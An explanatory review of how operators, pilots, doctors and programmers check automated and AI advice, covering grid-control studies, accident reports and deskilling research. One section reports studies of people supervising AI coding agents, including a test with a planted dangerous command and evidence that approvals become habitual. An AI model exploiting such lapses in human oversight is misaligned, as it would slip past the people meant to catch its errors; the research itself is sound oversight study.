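|---|---|
| 1–4 | Decides to analyse the next day's congestion, opens the tool, and selects the day and the version of the data |
| 5–6 | Looks over the default strategy, with every coupler closed, and finds the congested hours |
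| 7–10 | Opens a detailed table to see which lines are overloaded, and how badly compared with one another |
| 11–12 | Decides that action is needed and adds the tool's strategies to the overview |
| 13–14 | Compares the strategies and picks the best |
| 15–18 | Opens the detailed table for that strategy and looks at the load on individual lines |
| 19–20 | Opens a drawing of the substation and sees the exact switching actions |

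Operators went from the overview to individual lines twice, once to understand the problem and once to examine the solution. Steps 15 to 18 are a real check, because a line-by-line table can show a weakness that a summary leaves out. But the loads in that table come from the same forecast as the strategy. If the forecast underestimates sunshine, both the strategy and the figures supporting it will be wrong. None of the 20 steps compares the forecast with anything outside the tool. Operators may do that elsewhere, since the recordings cover only their work with GridOptions.

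All three operators followed the sequence the designers had expected, except that operators sometimes left out steps 19 and 20. The researchers scored the operators' consistency with one another at 99.3 out of 100. The omissions barely lowered this score, so a control room that used it to monitor checking could miss the loss of an important check.

### Known by heart or not looked at

According to Viebahn and colleagues, the operators skipped the drawing because they already knew the switching actions. This is plausible because the shortlist is fixed. If the same few strategies come up week after week, and the operators helped to evaluate them, they would learn nothing new from the drawing and could work from memory, as experts do.

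But an operator who opens the drawing could also notice that the plan differs from what they remember. Someone may have revised the strategy since the operator last used it, or it may involve a switch that nobody can operate remotely, which the designers wanted the tool to indicate. An operator who remembers last month's version perfectly would be just as confident as one who remembers the current version. Opening the drawing is therefore almost no use for most of the month, but becomes more useful when the list changes.

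The study cannot show whether operators knew the actions or merely assumed them, because the tool never proposed a poor solution in the test, as the researchers point out. Either way, operators would have behaved the same and got the same result. The recordings also end before the switching, which operators direct by telephone and which might have exposed a faulty memory.

A map of 20 steps shows what operators did but, unlike the AutoCAMS count of necessary readings, not which steps they could safely omit. The researchers could have asked each operator who left out the drawing to write down the switching actions, then compared the answers with the drawing. Correct answers would have shown that the operators knew the plan. To find out whether operators would notice a change, the researchers could have altered one switch in a familiar strategy.

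The ratings add a little support for the researchers' explanation. The eight operators' average trust score was 69.2 out of 100, which the researchers call moderate. They had little familiarity with AI tools and were neutral about relying on them, but positive about what AI could do for their work. The three recorded operators rated their workload at essentially zero. People who are somewhat wary and have time to spare should be inclined to check, so overload and uncritical trust are unlikely reasons for leaving out the drawing.

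Participants in the GridOptions test did their checking under good conditions, with no other tasks competing for their attention. The workload ratings came from three people who had just done a few tasks with a tool meant for planning a day ahead, and the trust questionnaire was largely about AI tools in general. An operator who uses GridOptions while a storm is bringing down lines might leave out steps 15 to 18 as well. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that results could differ in a more stressful situation.

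### What operators expect to need to know

For *Being in Control* (2025), Signe Svensson of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden interviewed 18 specialists in the Nordic countries, half of whom had worked as operators, and surveyed 15 operators of national transmission grids about how automation would change operators' work. Much of the automation they discussed uses fixed rules or conventional calculation, but it still takes over decisions that operators used to make.

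The operators wanted more automation. Grid companies are shortening the period for which they balance supply and demand from an hour to 15 minutes, and one operator wrote that nobody could do the present manual work that often. Twelve of the 15 operators expected more automated tools to make their tasks more efficient. Yet nine were dissatisfied with their current tools, citing bugs, too many separate systems, and new tools introduced without proper training.

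Most of the people Svensson consulted expected operators to need at least as much technical knowledge as they do now. They thought operators would have to understand both the grid and the automation, because someone who takes over from a failed system has to know what it was meant to be doing. But one operator wrote that the skills that come with automation, fixing bugs and learning how the algorithms work, may not be ones that operators want.

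Several interviewees described Bainbridge's problem from their own experience. One explained that operators now get much of their training on the job, by making decisions and running the system, so if a computer makes the decisions, the company will have to provide that practice separately. An operator who analyses the power system supported automation but asked about the manual procedures, "will we forget how to do it without automation?"

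Interviewees disagreed about checking. One analyst said that colleagues double-checked everything, but would personally rather calculate once and trust the process. An operator who balances the grid already spent much of the day validating forecasts of production and consumption, and expected to do more of this as automation increased. Both may be right about their own work. Repeating a calculation that a computer does reliably adds little, but a wrong forecast can make a correct calculation give bad advice. One interviewee said that when an algorithm acts during the operating hour, operators have to make their important decisions earlier, and those decisions are about the data the algorithm will use.

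These are the operators' expectations, and nobody tested whether their knowledge had changed. The fifteen volunteers may also differ from their colleagues, and the grid companies do not disclose how many operators they employ. But the answers raise a point that a test of operator understanding could easily leave out: whether operators know which inputs the automation depends on and can tell when one is wrong.

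### Letting operators steer the computation

GridOptions gives operators a list of strategies, but they cannot give it feedback. An operator who likes a strategy except for one substation has to look for another on the list. Stef Koster, who wrote a master's thesis at TenneT, worked on a two-way version in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (2025). Its aims included moving from one-way assistance to joint decisions and supporting reflection and learning.

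Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) based their design in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* on two think-aloud sessions with TenneT operators. The operators' reasoning depended on how much time they had and how uncertain the forecast was. As the hour being forecast approaches, uncertainty falls but operators have less time to think, so the researchers proposed a different kind of human-AI cooperation for each stage.

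A day ahead, the operator sees several conflicting forecasts, picks two, and asks the AI for strategies for each. The operator then has the AI test each strategy against the other forecast. Later, when the forecast is more certain, the operator fixes the configuration of one substation and asks the AI to optimise the rest, repeating this to build a series of plans to adopt as conditions change. If a line fails in real time, the operator limits the search to the affected region and a few minutes of computing, then chooses from the results.

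The day-ahead version shows what happens to a plan if its forecast is wrong, a check that the 20 steps lacked. It also gives operators more practice at predicting how power will flow through the network, which they don't need to do when accepting a finished plan. They need some idea of the flow to decide which substation to fix, and the next result shows whether they were right.

In an emergency, much of this disappears, because the design leaves the operator little reinterpretation to do between noticing the failure and adopting a plan. It includes a test of whether the grid would survive a second failure, but the AI runs it. An operator who never used the slower versions would get little practice from the fast one. Operators might also learn to request another optimisation whenever they were unsure, without thinking about why the last one had fallen short. Koster and colleagues have designed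 the system and sketched its screens, but have not reported a trial.

### Approvals by people who supervise AI agents

Software developers now supervise AI agents that write code and run commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approved 97% of requests for permission to act, but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. Most requests are harmless, so even users who read every request might approve nearly all of them. To test whether people were checking, the company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command, which 13.6% of them refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for an automatic check that would replace these requests, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they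 were not working on their own projects. Still, the fall within a session contrasts with AutoCAMS, where checking barely declined over 18 correct diagnoses. This may be because frequent small approvals reduce attention faster than occasional diagnoses do.

People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of agents' code by 400 people. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the code in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last, while their comments on specific lines became 22% less frequent. Their approval of code by human authors in the same projects did not rise. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the change, but the study did not measure the code's quality. The AI reference site jc-aiwiki summarises an Anthropic usage study in which experienced users let the agent act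 without asking in over 40% of sessions, compared with 20% for new users, but also interrupted it more often, at a rate of about 9% rather than 5%. An experienced plant operator might likewise stop confirming each action and watch for signs of trouble instead, but this works only if the signs appear before the damage occurs.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review. Developers of safety-critical systems reported approving actions this way more than others did for six of the seven types of action. In security work, the number of alerts limits checking. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites an industry survey in which security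 teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them. It also cites the only long study of analysts using language models in a live security centre. Those analysts used the models to make sense of alerts and mostly made the final judgement themselves.

### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which providers must design so that overseers can do their job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises what overseers must be able to do: watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, intervene in its operation, and disregard, override or reverse what it produces.

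The requirement does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU amended the Act and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). These uses include AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas or water. Under the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the notion of a "safety component" is crucial to deciding which systems count as high-risk. A system that automatically disconnects an overloaded line seems a clearer case of a safety component than a tool that suggests plans the evening before.

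Mitchell and colleagues object that rules like these barely address whether people can realistically meet them at each decision. They want developers to add pauses where judgement matters, and employers to rotate overseers and maintain their skills. Their position paper draws on other people's research and does not test these measures. But experiments with general warnings have had mixed results, which supports part of their objection.

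The GridOptions study, an ordinary usability test, found that operators could read the output, compare the options and choose for themselves, which covers several items on the list. The test contained no anomalies, so it gave no evidence that operators could detect one. To get that evidence, a provider would have to plant errors, including a bad forecast that left every table consistent with the recommended plan, and record whether operators found them.

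## Accident and incident reports

Some errors by automatic systems and their operators lead to accidents that investigators reconstruct almost minute by minute. Their reports can establish what operators had in front of them, what else they could have looked at, and why they didn't. Particularly good examples are the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports on a ship accident and a pipeline accident, and the British Ministry of Defence report on a missile battery that shot down a British military aircraft.

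All of these accidents involved conventional automation rather than a model that had learned from data. The investigations took between one and two years, so an accident in 2026 involving AI advice might not have a full report until 2028. The nitrogen blockage at the air-separation plant occurred in a setting closer to that of AI advice, but the description of it does not include what the operators looked at.

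### A ship that steered by an estimate

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people aboard, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the GPS antenna had come loose about 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and compass heading and ignores wind and current. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates. The ship drifted sideways at an average of about half a mile an hour, while the map display showed it within 200 metres of its planned track.

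The officers had several possible checks, but two of them could not have revealed the error.

| Check | What it could have shown | Why it did not help |
|---|---|---|
| Position alarm | Nothing | It compared two estimates based on the same compass and speed log. |
| Hourly plot on the chart | Nothing | The officers copied the positions from the GPS receiver. |
| Status code on the GPS receiver | The position was only an estimate | The characters were very small, and the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console. |
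| Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system | A growing gap between two positions | The second officer treated it as a backup in case the GPS failed. |
| Depth alarm | Shallow water, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding | It was set to zero instead of the usual 3 metres. |
| Radar at its 12-mile range | Nantucket | The second officer was using the 6-mile range. |

The position alarm was designed to go off when the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead-reckoned position differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, the difference stayed close to zero however far the ship drifted. The hourly plots, which the master had ordered and the officers made conscientiously, had the same flaw. In the inequality for the value of a check, *d* was zero for both the alarm and the plots, so neither had any value, however likely an error was.

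The other checks would have revealed the GPS error. The officers testified that they knew what the status code meant but had not seen it, although they read coordinates from the GPS receiver every hour. They resemble the AutoCAMS participants who opened a reading without taking it in. The chief officer testified that he compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 5 and 6 p.m. and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to believe, because a steady drift would have put the ship about 14 miles off its track by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

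These were missing observations, at the bottom of Rasmussen's decision ladder. The chief officer then misidentified a radar echo. He expected a buoy that marked the entrance to the shipping lane, and the echo appeared at the right time, bearing and distance, but it probably came from a different buoy, which marked a wreck. Experts often check a diagnosis by seeing whether what they expect happens next, and here it happened by coincidence. Glare on the water prevented him from confirming the buoy by eye. When the master asked about the buoy, the chief officer said the ship had passed it but didn't say he had seen it only on radar.

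The second officer, who took over at 8 p.m., had more evidence that something was wrong. He did not find the next buoy, and his lookouts reported a yellow light, high red lights where none should have been visible, and finally blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged each report but did nothing. He also told the master that he had seen the buoy, and later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He had the observations he needed to detect the error, but dismissed them because of the display.

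The NTSB thought the officers may have considered a second source of position unnecessary because the GPS had been reliable for three and a half years. It also faulted their training, which had been almost entirely on the job. Operators who learn on the job get little practice at recognising failures if the system rarely fails.

### A leak alarm that operators explained away

When an oil pipeline burst at Marshall, Michigan, on 25 July 2010, software correctly detected the leak, but the operators misjudged what was happening. They were in Edmonton, Canada, shutting the pipeline down for a planned ten-hour stop. According to the NTSB, three alarms from the nearest pumping station appeared almost at once. Within five minutes, the Material Balance System, leak-detection software that compares the oil entering the line with the oil leaving it, also raised an alarm.

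A specialist analyst interpreted these leak alarms for the operators and attributed them to *column separation*, a bubble of vapour in a pipe that liquid does not completely fill. The alarm soon cleared, as such alarms do when the flow stops, and two operators told investigators that they then stopped worrying about the low pressure. Nobody told the night-shift operator about the alarms when he took over.

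Both explanations fit the same balance:

oil in − oil out = oil filling the bubble + oil lost

Operators can tell a bubble from a large leak by pumping, because a bubble eventually fills and the pressure recovers. The night shift restarted the line twice and pumped for about an hour and a half in total, but the pressure did not rise. They sent about 683,000 gallons into the broken pipe, enough to fill roughly 3.6 miles of it when empty. The staff had an explanation for each oddity, including a closed pumping station and oil that had settled in low-lying sections. A supervisor had approved a third start when a gas company worker phoned to report oil on the ground, more than 17 hours after the rupture.

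In the ladder's terms, the operators had the observations but accepted a wrong identification and kept it even when new evidence contradicted it. The NTSB cited inadequate training as a reason the rupture went undetected, so this was mainly a failure of understanding. Canada's National Energy Board added that the company did not follow its approved procedures.

This suggests that a better display may not be enough. Rasmussen and Goodstein wanted computers to show operators mass balances, among other things, and this one correctly indicated that oil was missing. But the operators still needed to know how a bubble would behave differently from a leak. They also accepted the analyst's conclusion without the evidence behind it, much as they might accept an AI tool's. In both accidents, nobody told the person taking over the watch or shift about the doubts or alarms.

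The first diagnosis was not foolish, however. Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* reports that the line had had three column separations in the previous 12 months. It also quotes a safety expert's estimate that 99 out of 100 leak alarms are false. Taking that as the starting point, the odds against a rupture were 99 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the odds after a new observation:

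new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if there is no rupture / its probability if there is one)

Suppose, with invented figures, that an hour of pumping fails to raise the pressure 2% of the time if there is a bubble and 95% of the time if there is a rupture. If the pressure has not risen after an hour, the chance of a rupture increases to about a third.

Sending someone to look for a rupture was worthwhile even before the restart. Cleanup costs had passed $767 million by the time the NTSB finished its report, and 81% of the oil escaped during the restarts. If the cost was proportional to the volume spilled, not restarting would have saved about $620 million. Assuming a 1% chance of a rupture and a 50% chance that the person sent would find it, the expected saving from checking was about $3 million. Nobody could have known the final cost, but the expected saving would have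 been $31,000 even if the avoidable loss had been a hundred times smaller. The operators could reasonably have thought a bubble was far more likely than a rupture and still sent someone to look.

### One minute to identify an aircraft

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq War, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery.

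The soldiers did check, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), by sending the electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but they received no reply. The Tornado's transponder probably had a power failure that its crew could not see. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have it loaded. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers, who had about a minute to decide, also lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have identified the aircraft.

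The computer misidentified a Tornado descending to land as an anti-radiation missile. Its criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit the aircraft as well. Telling the soldiers to check more carefully would have done little good, because they had almost no means of correcting the error.

The crew might still have waited before firing. The ministry's inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew therefore skipped the evaluation step on the ladder, in which they would have compared the risk of waiting with the risk of hitting a friendly aircraft. Their doctrine had settled that question beforehand, so they did not choose to skip the step. According to FlightGlobal, a separate US inquiry found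 that the newly trained crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement.

Many writers use the Patriot shootings as an example of automation bias. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) do so in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, and add that the operators had noticed that some of the displays were wrong, a detail the ministry does not mention. But they argue that following a wrong cue counts as bias only if evidence against it was accessible. By the ministry's account, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had access to hardly any such evidence.

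Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak bias, in which people do not consult the contrary evidence, from strong bias, in which they know of it and follow the machine anyway. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers showed weak bias when they did not consult the Loran-C. The second officer's response to the missing buoy looks like strong bias, though he may never have recognised it as evidence that the GPS was wrong.

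Distrusting automation can also cause harm, so it is not a general remedy. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) contrasts the Army's Patriot with the Navy's AEGIS combat system, where it describes a bias against the automation as the cause of harm. The operators at Marshall would also have done better to believe their leak alarm.

### Hindsight and the shifts that nobody investigates

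Investigators know which of the many signals mattered, but the *Royal Majesty*'s second officer had to deal with each one as it came, without knowing that a shoal lay ahead. Investigators can partly guard against this hindsight. For example, fishing vessels tried to radio a cruise ship almost two hours before the grounding, and the NTSB considered it reasonable that the second officer did not respond. The calls conveyed no urgency, were mixed with conversation in Portuguese, and gave a position about 17 miles from where he believed he was. His lookouts' reports were harder to dismiss, but they too probably seemed less significant at the time than they do when listed afterwards.

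Much of the evidence about what people looked at comes from their own testimony, given when their jobs may be at stake. The chief officer's account of his Loran-C comparisons shows how unreliable such testimony can be. Instrument logs help, but a ship's log does not record where an officer looked.

Accident reports also leave out the shifts on which operators skipped the same check and nothing happened. To know how much skipping a check raises the risk, we need to know how common it is on ordinary shifts:

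relative risk = (odds that operators skipped the check before an accident) / (odds that they skip it on any shift)

An accident report can show whether operators skipped a check before one accident, but it usually doesn't show how often they skip it across all shifts. Estimating whether skipping the check is associated with accidents requires both rates. Suppose operators skipped the check before 90% of accidents, which gives odds of 9. If they also skip it on 90% of all shifts, the relative risk is 9/9, or 1, and there is no association. If they skip it on 30% of shifts, the odds are about 0.43 and the relative risk is 9/0.43, or about 21.

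Accident reports also leave out near misses. If the Patriot crew had waited a little longer and the symbol had changed, there would probably have been no inquiry, even though the computer would have made the same mistake. Investigators don't normally write reports about the times an operator checked the advice and rejected it. Accident reports can therefore show that experienced professionals sometimes overlook strong evidence for hours with lives at stake, but not how often this happens.

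### Which of these were automation failures?

In most laboratory experiments, the aid gives one wrong diagnosis or stops working. Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson argue in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that real failures are more complicated. Their dispute with Wickens and colleagues over the reactor crews had been partly about whether a stuck valve counted as an automation failure. Skraaning and Jamieson object that defining automation failure too narrowly or too broadly limits what a model of human performance can explain, and they use three aviation events to challenge the narrow definition.

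They propose several groups of failures. In an *elementary* failure, the automation loses a function because of a fault of its own, such as a programming error or a loss of power. A *systemic* failure arises from the way parts work together, as when a sensor sends false data to a computer that then works as designed. In a *human-automation interaction breakdown*, the design does not suit its users, for example because it hides which mode it is in. They list mistakes by people and organisations separately.

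The *Royal Majesty* accident is a good example of a systemic failure. When the cable came loose, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning and marked its data as invalid. The autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read that mark, because its engineers expected a failed GPS to send blank or frozen positions. Apart from the cable, each device worked as its maker intended. An experiment that switched off the GPS would have tested a failure that is much easier to notice.

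The journal published 15 replies. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), by Randall Mumaw, argues that human factors specialists should concentrate on how the interface conveys what the automation is doing, whether or not it has failed. This fits the ship's grounding, which a large warning on the main console would probably have prevented. It fits Marshall less well, because the alarms were in plain view. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that it is better to learn how automation tends to fail before designing a remedy.

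Other replies looked beyond the machine. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* places failures in a system of several people and several machines. This fits the Marshall case, which involved an analyst, operators and a poor handover. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, discusses the limits of the concept of automation failure as the boundaries of the system widen, and favours allowing several definitions. Skraaning and Jamieson worry that a term covering every bad outcome would be useless for designing an experiment. The Tornado case illustrates both positions, because a faulty transponder, a missing code, delayed equipment, broad criteria and a doctrine of firing early all contributed, and an experimenter could hardly reproduce them all at once.

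*Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) sorts failures differently, by applying Rasmussen's levels of skill, rule and knowledge to the machine. It argues that present machines lack a good enough model of the world to work at the knowledge-based level. That reasonably describes an autopilot that follows rules, but it may not hold for the AI models of 2026.

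In their reply, Kanaan and Donmez gave some evidence that experiments use a narrow range of failures. They applied Skraaning and Jamieson's categories to research on automated driving and found only two studies with a systemic failure. Experimenters also tend to make failures random, so participants can learn how often an aid fails but not when to expect a failure. In real work, failures often follow a pattern that an experienced operator can learn.

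The *Royal Majesty* accident suggests a harder test for experiments on AI advice than the usual wrong diagnosis. For example, a stuck flowmeter at the methanol tank could mislead both the AI and the operator. The experimenter would then have to count how many independent readings people opened, because someone could open five that all depended on the same meter.

Skraaning and Jamieson acknowledge having no evidence yet that their categories affect operators differently. They have begun experiments at Halden on how operators respond to systemic failures in a simulated reactor.

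## Studies of knowledge and skill after long use

An operator may work with the same AI tool for ten years, but most of the experiments described so far ended within a day. Skills that took years to build may take months or years to fade, and a short experiment would miss the decline. The nearest thing to long-term evidence comes from airline pilots, who have supervised automatic systems for decades, and from doctors who use AI to look for growths in the bowel.

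### Sixteen pilots without their computers

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, about three-quarters of those hours in aircraft with a flight management computer. Pilots enter the route into this computer before departure, and it calculates distances, times and fuel and directs the aircraft from each point to the next. The researchers took away different parts of the automation in turn. A copilot carried out tasks on request but gave no advice.

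The pilots could still fly by hand. Without the autopilot or the flight director (a display that shows the pilot which way to move the controls), they missed one of 48 course assignments and five of 48 altitude assignments while arriving at the airport. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised flying this way.

The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the flight. Without the flight management computer, they had to navigate by radio beacons and charts, which none of them had practised recently. All but one could tune a beacon and fly to it, so they had not forgotten how the equipment worked. But seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, six then failed to fly the heading printed on the chart, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no errors of this kind.

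Hand flying is mostly skill-based control in Rasmussen's terms, while keeping track of a flight takes rules and reasoning. Casner and colleagues had expected the two abilities to decline differently because of a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer. After four months without flying, the pilots in that experiment kept most of their hand-flying skills, but their memory for procedures and their mental picture of the flight got much worse.

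The researchers also disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made the pilot's own altimeter lag. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 compared the altimeter with the others in the cockpit. The five who didn't all strayed from their altitude. When the researchers blocked the airspeed sensors, making every airspeed reading wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times.

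These results don't prove that automation caused the pilots to lose skills. Nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier, and the study had no comparison group of pilots who still navigated by hand. Three of the 16 did not recall much early training with puzzling instrument readings, so they may never have been very skilled at handling them.

The researchers looked for a cause by asking pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when they used the flight management computer, and 5% of the time without it. Those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, but with 16 pilots the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow what the computer is doing keep their skills, and that those whose attention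 wanders lose them. That may be right, but a pilot who was just inattentive that day would also have made more errors.

This is the long-term evidence closest to supervisory control, because the pilots had monitored automatic systems for years and had to take over when something failed. But the flight management computer flies the route itself, whereas an AI adviser leaves each action to the operator, who may learn from taking it.

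### Endoscopists before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Near the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

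The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). After they started using it, they found at least one in 22.4% of patients examined with the AI off (145 of 648). The fall was six percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The main objection is that the later patients differed from the earlier ones. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics could take more people from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. These extra patients may have had fewer adenomas. The later patients were also slightly younger, and the doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over but 15% of younger ones. But more of the later patients were men, which should have raised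 the detection rate.

Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60, and the fall remained. They could not adjust for the reason for the examination, which was unknown for more than a third of patients, or for how long the doctors spent looking, which was not recorded.

With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below their rate before they began using it. This could be because the new patients had fewer adenomas, or because the doctors had become less watchful and the AI made up only part of the difference.

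The fall also came within a few months. The doctors had been in practice for 27.6 years on average and still did almost half of their examinations without AI, so they are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like in that time. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. Inattention would also worry a plant manager, but it may need a different remedy from lost knowledge.

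van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the study, prefer to speak of "skill reallocation". Doctors may put less effort into spotting growths and more into other parts of the examination, which is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills they need without AI. Three of the study's authors replied that they had designed it to generate hypotheses and that the field now needed rigorous trials.

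*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial with 13 doctors and 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of patients in whom the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
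|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors improved significantly while they had the AI, and no other change was significant. Neither group was significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it.

This is reassuring, but it contradicts the Polish result less than it may seem to. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors had gained about two years of practice by the last phase, which could hide a loss, and the trial had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. An effect that lasts only while doctors have access to AI could therefore appear in Poland but be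 gone by the last phase in Norway.

Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, but warn that doctors' growing experience makes this result hard to interpret. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, draws a firmer conclusion and calls the result reassuring. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one.

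Colonoscopy resembles the monitoring part of supervisory control, since the doctor watches a screen for an uncommon sign while an aid points out candidates. It requires much less of the reasoning an operator needs to work out why a tank's pressure is falling and predict what will happen next. Doctors also get no immediate feedback when they miss an adenoma, whereas an operator who misses the cause can see the pressure keep falling.

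### Newcomers who learn with an AI

Newcomers who have an AI from their first day may never gain the knowledge that experienced operators can lose. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied this with 52 programmers who had to use Trio, a software library new to them. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write correct code for the whole task if asked. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI on how the library works, what given code does, and where its errors are.

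The AI group scored 17% lower on the quiz, a statistically significant difference, but was not significantly faster. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, although more than half had coded for at least seven years. So general coding experience did not make up for skipping the work of learning something new.

Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and sorted the AI users by how they worked. People who asked for explanations or put conceptual questions to the AI averaged between 65% and 86% on the quiz, depending on their approach. People who had the AI write the code or fix their errors averaged between 24% and 39%. Participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable programmers may have asked better questions. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because its members ran into errors and had to resolve them.

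Finding an error in code is similar to diagnosing a fault in a plant, and an operator who accepts every AI diagnosis also misses the practice of working through a problem when stuck. Unlike code, though, a plant can change while the operator is thinking. The quiz also came straight after a single session of less than an hour, so we don't know whether the AI users would have caught up over the following weeks.

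*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar result with logic puzzles. People solved puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again, and those who had requested AI did worse in the last phase. They may have found the puzzles harder to begin with, so requesting AI may not have caused the worse performance.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a much longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest website, from 2018 to 2025. A stronger pattern of AI-style practice was associated with slower growth in skill for most users, but not for those on the rosters of two elite competitions. Among newer users who reached one of these competitions, a larger shift towards that style was associated with better performance without AI. The proposed explanation is that the competitions ban AI, so they select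 people who use it to practise more and exclude people who use it to avoid practising. A plant that tests its operators without decision support might select them in the same way.

### What a long-term study needs

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled experiments can measure whether people learn, but only on a small scale, while usage records cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they could do alone.

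Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose a trial that could fill part of this gap. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 examined how people's behaviour changes with continued use. Their trial would compare people who face the same decision at the same time but have different histories of using the algorithm. The following example uses invented figures to show how this could work in a control room.

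| Operator's history | Correct diagnoses today |
|---|---|
| Has never had the aid | 80% |
| Gets the aid today for the first time | 90% |
| Has had the aid all year and still has it | 86% |
| Had the aid all year and loses it today | 70% |

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects from such comparisons:

immediate effect = 90 − 80 = +10

habituation effect = 86 − 90 = −4

global effect = 86 − 80 = +6

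skilling effect = 70 − 80 = −10

A trial that compared only operators who always had the aid with operators who never did would show a gain of six points. It would not show that operators had lost ten points in their ability to work alone, or that the aid had become less useful over the year.

A study needs a comparison group of operators who never get the aid, because everyone's performance may change over a year for other reasons. The Polish study had no such group, so it could not show whether doctors who never had AI also detected less when screening stopped.

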